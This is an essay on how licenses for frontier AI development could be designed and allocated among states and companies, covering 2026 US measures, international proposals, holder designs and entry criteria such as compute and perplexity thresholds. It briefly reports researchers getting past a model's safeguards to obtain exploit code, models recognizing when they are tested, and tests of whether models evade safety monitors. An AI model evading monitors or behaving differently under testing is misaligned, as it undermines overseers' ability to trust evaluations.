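# Allocating Frontier AI Development Licenses Among States and Companies

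## What a frontier AI license is and where licensing stands

A frontier AI development license would be a permit that governments agree to require of anyone building the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no such license exists, and no international body has the power to grant one. Any proposal for one has to specify who may build these models, a question that ordinary safety rules can leave open.

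Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December, so a license tied to that definition alone would cover different models every year. A workable license needs a measurable threshold above which a developer must have permission. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, a data center running 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total, so it would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the planned length of the run can calculate the total before training starts. California, New York and the European Union already use compute thresholds in law, but these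 trigger duties such as reporting rather than a requirement to get permission.

The alternative is to measure what a model can do. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but they can only be tested once a model exists. Testing therefore suits a rule about release. A license to develop has to come before the training run, when an authority could only test the applicant's previous model and guess at the capabilities of the next one.

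### Capped and uncapped licenses

Pilot's licenses are uncapped, so anyone who passes the medical, the exams and the flight test gets one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes occupational licensing as a legal limit on an occupation to people who meet the state's credentials and remain in good standing. Radio licenses have to be limited in number because two stations on the same frequency in the same city interfere with each other. A regulator therefore has to turn away some competent broadcasters.

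A cap (a fixed maximum number of licenses) makes the question of allocation hard to avoid. Suppose twelve developers meet every safety and security requirement, but the treaty allows only five licenses. The licensing authority, the body that grants the licenses, must refuse seven qualified applicants on some ground other than safety or security. It might refuse them because they applied later, bid less, or come from a country that already has its share. Any such ground favors some applicants over others. All twelve have a reason to fight over which one the authority uses, because the five license holders earn a license rent, the extra profit that comes from keeping the other seven out.

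Interference forces a cap on the number of radio licenses. Two companies can train AI models on the same day without disrupting each other's work, so a cap on AI licenses needs another justification, such as the danger of a race between developers or a limit on how many sites inspectors can watch.

The problem remains even without a cap. Suppose a treaty set no limit on the number of licenses but required a data center of a size that exists in only five states. The other 188 members of the United Nations would have no eligible applicant, so they would be excluded just as if the treaty had named the five. Criteria can also explicitly treat countries differently. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule of January 2025 on advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), put countries into tiers with different levels of access. The Trump administration rescinded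 it that May, according to the Harvard Law Review. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed a stricter worldwide licensing regime without tiers among the possible replacements.

The two kinds of license are also less distinct than they seem, because the cost of meeting a standard can limit how many developers qualify. If eight developers could afford a $100 million security standard but only three could afford a $2 billion one, choosing the second would limit licenses to at most three developers, even if the treaty sets no cap.

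The designer of a licensing system has many decisions to make, and the early ones constrain the later ones. They include whether states, companies or joint projects may hold a license, what criteria they must meet, and which developers and states could meet them today. If licenses are capped, the designer must also set the number, choose the first holders from among incumbents and newcomers, and decide how many licenses go to the United States, China and other powers. Smaller states may want to share a license, and developing countries may ask for reserved places. States without a license will expect something in return for staying out, as most states did when they renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The designer must also decide how long licenses last, whether they can be transferred, and how latecomers can get one, and should be ready to answer those left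 without a license when they ask whether the allocation is just.

### The United States, June to August 2026

The United States has the closest thing to a frontier license. It developed in about nine weeks, under an administration that had said it did not intend to create one.

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). PBS reported that he had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead over China. The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, sets the threshold on the test that determines which models count as "covered frontier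 models". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model is covered, may give the government up to 30 days' access before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The White House repeated the disclaimer in a fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and added that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

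Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement by another route. On June 9 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either version anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

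Amazon raised the alarm after its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed the significance of this, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions on June 30. The worldwide shutdown had lasted 18 days by then, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

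The letter's legality is far from clear. Lutnick relied on export-control statutes and regulations, but the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. Mayer Brown said a worldwide requirement on these grounds, whatever the country or end use, was "without precedent". An Anthropic customer sued on June 23.

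Two White House offices asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 companies on June 26. But it wrote in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

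The framework came last. On August 3 a White House official announced that it was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, people briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what outsiders could not establish about it, including which models it covers.

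Adam Conner had already argued that all this amounts to licensing, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group. In Conner's view, no single step creates a licensing regime, but together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. Conner argues that "voluntary" means little once the government has shown a company's competitors what it can do to them. Conner also cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, a phrase that would also describe a permit. The Center is a political opponent of the administration, but Stratfor, a firm that sells geopolitical analysis, described the same shift in June in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

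The administration says it cooperates with industry and licenses nobody. The text of the order supports this. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, also points out that a mandatory permit system would have needed a statute, and the order invokes none. OpenAI, too, described its own case as voluntary. When six companies signed safety commitments at the White House in September, Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing them, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

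Conner has the stronger argument about June and early July, but a weaker case about the framework itself, because nobody outside can check what it requires. The order did not compel anyone to act, but the letter to Anthropic did, and OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI acted because it feared a similar letter.

Even on Conner's reading, however, the government was licensing release and access rather than development. Anthropic could still train new models under the letter, and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready to launch when officials asked it to hold back. The government came closest to controlling development when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's own newest models. It also rationed early access by approving the organizations that got Mythos 5 back first and asking for a say over the first users of GPT-5.6. It published no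 criteria in either case, so a company left off either list could not learn how to qualify.

### International calls, September to December 2026

Governments outside the United States called for common rules on frontier AI in the autumn, but none of their proposals addresses who may develop it.

The statement that came nearest to a licensing proposal was signed on September 22 by the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A licensing authority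 would also need thresholds and a means of verification, but it would decide in advance whether a developer could cross a threshold, rather than convene states once that had happened. The signatories also wanted to avoid a deeper divide between nations over who benefits from AI, which bears on what states without a license might receive. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

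France then organized its own group. On November 9, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down, but the signers set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not join. A licensing regime would need the consent of the United States and China most, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

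The United Nations General Assembly created two forums on AI in August 2025. A scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate dialogue brings governments together to discuss how to govern AI. Neither forum can permit or forbid anyone to develop a model.

The United Kingdom, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, has the most definite plan for a negotiation. *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the Prime Minister's offer in September of Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China. On November 30 Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent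 experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. A compact on these lines would govern how developers behave, and any number of developers in any country could comply with it.

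## Choosing whether states, companies or joint projects hold the license

A licensing treaty must define who may hold a license before setting the qualifications. Companies train nearly all frontier models, so they are the obvious candidates. But treaties bind states, and many states will want control over a technology with military uses. Some proposals therefore give the license to a project that several governments run together. The main designs differ in who applies, who grants the license, who is liable for a breach and who keeps the profit.

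| Design | Who applies | Who grants | Who is punished for a breach | Who keeps the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing | Companies | An international authority | The company | The company |
| Certified jurisdictions | States for certificates, companies for licenses | An international body certifies states; national regulators license companies | The company at home; the state through lost trade | The company |
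| National allotments | Companies, to their own government | The treaty allots licenses to states, which pass them on | The state, which can then punish the company | The company, or the state if it sells the license |
| Single public project | Nobody; governments join the project | The founding governments | Anyone who trains a frontier model outside the project, if the treaty bans this | Member states and any partner companies |
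| Open investment | The company | The government of the state where it is incorporated | The company | Shareholders worldwide, after tax |

### Licensing companies directly

Under direct licensing, a company that wants to train a model above the threshold sends its plans to an international authority, which checks them, inspects the data center and grants or refuses the license. If the company then trains a larger model than the license allows, the authority fines it or revokes the license. Because the same authority reviews all applicants, a developer gains nothing by moving to a country with lax regulators.

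The drawback is that inspections could expose the techniques behind the most advanced models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect that checking these models' safety would require access to the techniques, and that an international body with this access would probably leak them. The United States is unlikely to let an agency with Chinese staff study OpenAI's training methods, and China would object just as strongly to American inspectors.

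The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but an AI authority would have to inspect the leaders in AI. The agency also refers violations to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues consider too political and slow for AI.

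### Certifying jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the licensing of companies to them. It would work as follows:

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI companies, data centers and the regulators themselves.
2. Each state writes the standards into law and sets up a regulator. A state that can't afford one may ask the organization to monitor its companies, but must still impose the penalties itself.
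3. The organization checks whether the state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
5. A state that stops enforcing the standards loses its certificate, and with it access to those markets and chips.

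The standards could require three kinds of domestic license. The first would cover each model above a compute threshold. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP in 2023, with adjustments over time. The second would cover the companies that train such models, and the third would cover data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data center could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company, which would make it hard for developers to avoid the regulator by renting chips.

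The import ban gives states a reason to want the certificate. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $8 billion a year abroad and would spend $1 billion a year complying with the standards. If certified states buy three-quarters of those exports, staying outside the system costs the companies $6 billion a year, so their government has a strong reason to join. If certified states buy only a tenth, staying outside costs $0.8 billion, which is less than complying. The system therefore needs several large markets from the start.

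Trager and colleagues would strengthen enforcement by making the import ban a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to others to punish a treaty violator, because punishment is costly. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with the violator would risk its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

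Similar arrangements exist in aviation and finance. The US aviation regulator can bar airlines from countries that fall short of international safety standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues note that it's harder to tell whether money laundering fell. AI would also be harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified state.

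The proposal would leave two gaps if it were used as the basis for frontier licenses. It sets no limit on how many companies a certified state may license, so a treaty with a cap would need additional provisions. It also covers only civilian AI, so a government could train the same model in a military program without affecting its certificate.

### Giving each state an allotment

A treaty with a cap could give each state a number of licenses to pass on to companies. Suppose a state receives three licenses and six of its companies qualify. How the government chooses among them determines who gets the license rent. If a license brings its holder an extra $2 billion a year for five years, a company could bid up to about $10 billion for it, ignoring interest. An auction would move much of that money to the public, while a free license would leave it with the company.

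The state would answer to the other parties for any breach. They might cut its allotment from three licenses to two, and that risk would give the government a reason to supervise all three holders closely. But the government could take the lost license from a holder that had obeyed the rules.

Allotments also leave the choice of license holders to national politics. Unless the treaty required an open procedure, the US government could choose them without publishing its criteria, as it did when it restored access to Mythos 5.

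### Creating a single public project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making one international institution the only place in the world where anyone may train models above a compute threshold. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would order cloud providers in their territory to block larger training runs and verify one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and restrict their export to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

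The consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Members would share the scientific results and, later, the economic gains, but the proposal gives no formula for dividing them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partnership would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which allied governments share the cost and receive different levels of access. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. Allies could object or withdraw, but would probably have no formal vote. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

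To get its monopoly, the consortium needs a worldwide ban, which nearly every state that could host a large data center would have to agree to. Belfield's partnership would instead get its monopoly through chipmakers, who would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Private developers could join it, build smaller models or build on the partnership's models. This plan relies on the few companies that make advanced chips, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

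Belfield's plan looks easier to start, but it excludes China. A Chinese developer that managed to train a frontier model would break no rule that China had accepted, so the partnership would have no violation to punish. The consortium would be open to all states, including China, but Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would agree to it. They also accept that security may require keeping most members out of the most advanced research. Those members would give up the right to develop frontier AI in return for a share of the results and a safer world.

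### Opening private ownership to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that leaves development with private companies and lets people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The model works with one company or several. In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares to the public. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may also buy shares, though any one country might be limited to around 20%. The US government would still regulate the company and could halt its work on more advanced models. If the government wanted only one developer, it could require a license by law and grant the sole license to this company.

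Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom imagines class A shares with one vote each, class B with 10 and class C with 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the other 99%, class C owners would have 91% of the votes, and a country that held 20% of the company in class A shares would have less than 2%. The vote numbers are only Bostrom's illustration, but a company with this kind of structure could spread its profits widely while a few owners kept control.

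Foreign investors would also need protection against the US government seizing the company. Bostrom suggests treaty commitments and data centers in several countries. A more unusual safeguard would give foreign governments keys to the company's data centers, which would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval signals. If nine governments had keys and the data centers needed four signals, any six governments could shut the data centers down by withholding their signals.

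Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he puts world stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and the national project at 0.96. The gap is small, and the comparison leaves out the extra votes of class B and C shares. Bostrom acknowledges that most tax on the profits would go to the United States.

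### The case for state holders

Governments can protect a model from theft better than companies can. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Stopping a foreign service would take intrusive background checks and sealed workspaces, and a company is unlikely to adopt these while its competitors don't. But a government can impose these measures without holding the license itself. Bostrom points out that governments already do this with private arms manufacturers, by vetting staff and stationing officials in the plants.

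States are also easier to hold to a treaty because they can't move, while a company that loses its license can close and its staff can start again in another country. The strongest objection is that an authority could revoke a company's license far more easily than it could force a powerful state such as the United States or China to stop a national program. Certification makes a state answerable for its companies without making it a developer, though it would also be hard to enforce against the largest states.

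The argument about military use has already reached the courts. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk to stop all military suppliers from contracting with it, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the designation violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the label over one judge's dissent (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

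A government that held the license itself would not have to bargain with a supplier over such limits. Supporters of private holders would answer that this bargaining is valuable because it gives someone outside the government a chance to refuse.

### The case for private holders

Companies know how to build frontier models. In 2025 Bostrom found no publicly known frontier project run by a national government or an international organization. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, but the leading models still come from companies. A government takeover could also drive away the people who make a company valuable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this worry restrains even China, which could easily force its companies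 to cooperate but might lose researchers and slow the companies' work.

A license holder does not have to build the model itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an Intelsat-style project that would contract development out to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. This could keep the companies' expertise, though researchers may still leave if the work becomes slower or more secretive.

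Competition is another argument for private holders, since rival companies try different methods and have to win customers. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that under state control, companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians instead. But a cap on licenses would create much the same problem with private holders, because companies would lobby hard for a license worth, say, $10 billion whether or not the government owned any of them.

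Private holders can also check the power of the state. Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to defend its position in court, which would not have happened if the Pentagon had owned the model. But the Pentagon could still use other suppliers, so one company's refusal can achieve little while its competitors are willing to help. With only one or two license holders, a refusal would matter much more, and the government would have a stronger reason to override it. A company's ability to refuse is therefore likely to last only while the government can manage without it.

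Companies may also become a danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first developer of AGI gained enough power to act as a world government. Corporate boards were not designed to control that kind of power, and a chief executive might outmaneuver or ignore the board. The same note says a private company is the developer least likely to reach that position, because its government could step in. This weakens the case against private holders, but only if the government notices in time and is under democratic control.

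The line between state and private holders is also less clear in practice than in a treaty. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually starts with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. A company could hold a license in its own name while its government decided what it built. Treaty drafters should therefore consider who can order a training run, as well as who owns the company.

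Much of this disagreement is about two separate jobs. States are better placed to answer for a breach, and companies are better at building models. Certification and allotments can assign these jobs to different holders, so they are more promising than designs that give both to one, but neither solves the problem of military programs.

### A company with ties to three states

Suppose a company is incorporated in Canada, trains its models in Norway, and is 60% owned by Japanese investors. Its license allows a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the company uses three times as much.

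Under direct licensing, the authority would punish the company, and no state would be responsible unless the treaty made it so. The authority would still need states' help to stop the training run. Norway could cut power to the data center, and Canada could act against the company and its directors.

Norway would be the state most at risk of losing its certification, because the import rule of Trager and colleagues depends on where a company trained its model. If Norway lost its certificate, every other developer that trained there would lose access to the certified markets too. Canada could also face questions if it had not checked the company's record before licensing it.

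A state that passed its allotted license to a company would be responsible for that company, much as a sponsoring state is for a seabed mining company. If Canada passed its license to a company with a data center in Norway, Canada would be responsible for a site that its inspectors could not enter without Norway's permission. Canada could require an inspection agreement with Norway before passing on the license.

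**A single public project.** Under the consortium's rules, the company could not have had a license, and Norway would be at fault for failing to block the run. Belfield's partnership would do its own training in the United States, so the US government would answer for that training. It would deal with the company in Norway mainly by cutting off the company's supply of advanced chips.

Under **open investment**, Canada would be responsible, because Bostrom puts the company under the law of the state where it is incorporated. A 20% limit on each country's holdings would also rule out the Japanese stake.

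None of the designs would hold Japan responsible for the breach, even though Japanese investors could have elected the board that ordered it. To address this, Canada could review who controls the company before granting a license. The United States already reviews foreign investment in its defense companies, and can cap foreign ownership or limit foreign investors' voting rights.

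## Setting the entry criteria

Once a treaty defines who may hold a license, it has to set out what an applicant must prove. Some entry criteria set the trigger, which determines what training runs need a license. Others apply to the developer or to the host state, where the developer trains its models. Strict conditions on developers and states achieve little if the trigger doesn't cover the models that matter.

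### What triggers the need for a license

Three laws already contain thresholds that a treaty could borrow.

| Law | Model threshold | Developer threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | None | Test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
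| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

A data center that needs 29 days to exceed the American thresholds would exceed the European one in about three. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and other later training toward its threshold. Without that rule, a developer could stop just short of the threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current U.S. state law.

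A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.3 × 10^24 in seven years, below all three thresholds.

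The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high to catch some frontier language models. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the count includes all later training, and worries that this undermines any treaty that relies on monitoring large data centers. Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models may have used more.

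An authority could lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold also covers inefficient developers whose models are far behind the frontier. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models avoids this problem but makes the rule harder to predict.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on the model instead of the computation. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a test text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that average; both are lower for better models. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

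Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity just as extra chips do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who called perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

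Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits that they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He forecasts that new capabilities will appear as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed common limits on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

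Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. According to Faisal, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

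Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two worries from Kaplan's reply. Labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to invent better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a rival might steal those unused methods, or the lab might apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed.

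Labs are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two labs' models have the same total loss of 200 on a text. A lab that splits the text into 200 tokens would report a loss per token of 1.0, and one that splits it into 250 would report 0.8. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could easily build a shared test text.

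Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite and no perplexity limit would stop it. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues still favor starting with a perplexity limit and improving on it later, if an outside party judges compliance. Kaplan would combine three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would verify the results.

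Kaplan's figures are a strong reason not to use perplexity as the only trigger for a license. Timing is another reason, because before training a developer can calculate the compute exactly but can only forecast the model's loss. A compute threshold could determine who must apply, and the license could set a loss at which the holder must pause for a review.

### What a developer must show

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal for the United States, would create three kinds of license:

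- A **training license** for developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants must present detailed plans for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting a model down.
- A **compute license** for data centers and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An **application license** for developers who build products on a licensed model. They must declare the purpose and sector, and products much like those already licensed get automatic approval.

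The compute license covers data centers so small that one at the threshold would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten of them together could do it in about four months, so the low threshold makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among sites.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a lighter regime modeled on aircraft certification. Under his proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on these grounds, with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic's accompanying framework uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Quartz (2026).

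Under Amodei's proposal, a company could finish training a model that it would never be allowed to release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, warns that rules on release alone come too late if another country steals the model from an insecure data center. Amodei partly addresses this risk by requiring developers to protect their model weights.

ControlAI also wants developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its text forbids certain systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", where "cannot" must be a mistake for "can". Even with the wording corrected, an applicant for a training license would have to base its safety case on its previous model and on forecasts.

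Smith would require tests at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards, but thinks the science of evaluation is at an early stage. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, so good results may also become weaker evidence.

Security against theft is easier to check because an authority can hire people to try to break in. Amodei would require developers to arrange such attempts regularly. Smith suggests secure facilities and hardware, limits on access to the weights, and programs to catch disloyal staff. The treaty should specify which attackers the defenses must withstand, from criminal gangs to foreign intelligence services.

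Outside audits have met more political resistance. According to CSIS, lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the bills became law, but Illinois kept it in SB 315. Amodei would have the audits done by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors will win more business. The authority could avoid this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

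Neither ControlAI's proposal nor Amodei's essay includes a requirement that applicants prove they could pay for an accident. A treaty should include one, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate anyone. US state bills use damage of more than $1 billion as one definition of a catastrophe, so $1 billion could be the minimum insurance cover. If an insurer charged 2% a year, that cover would cost $20 million annually. A leading company could easily pay that, but a university laboratory probably could not.

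License holders could pool the cost of accidents, as American nuclear power operators do. Those operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, they contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. But insurers have little experience from which to price AI catastrophes, and the worst ones could cost more than any fund could cover.

### What the host state must accept

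The host state has to join the treaty, because otherwise it has no obligation to stop an illegal training run. Some proposals ask for much more. The coalition of democracies in Amodei's essay would share chips among its members, deny chips to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but China is unlikely to accept the condition on repression. A treaty that needs China from the start would have to leave that condition out of its entry criteria.

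Inspectors need access to more than the licensed data centers, since a cheater would train elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in 1991, when it discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear sites. The agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. An AI treaty could require similar access, along with records of chip sales and electricity use.

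The size of the site that inspectors must find depends on the threshold. With chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period takes about 2,900. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms therefore means that inspectors must look for smaller sites and states must accept more intrusive inspections.

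The host state also needs a regulator that can understand what it inspects. Smith lists its needs as technical staff, money, computing resources and the ability to act quickly. ControlAI would put commissioners from both main American parties in charge, give them staggered terms, and let an expert board order the shutdown of dangerous models. Industry fees could fund the agency.

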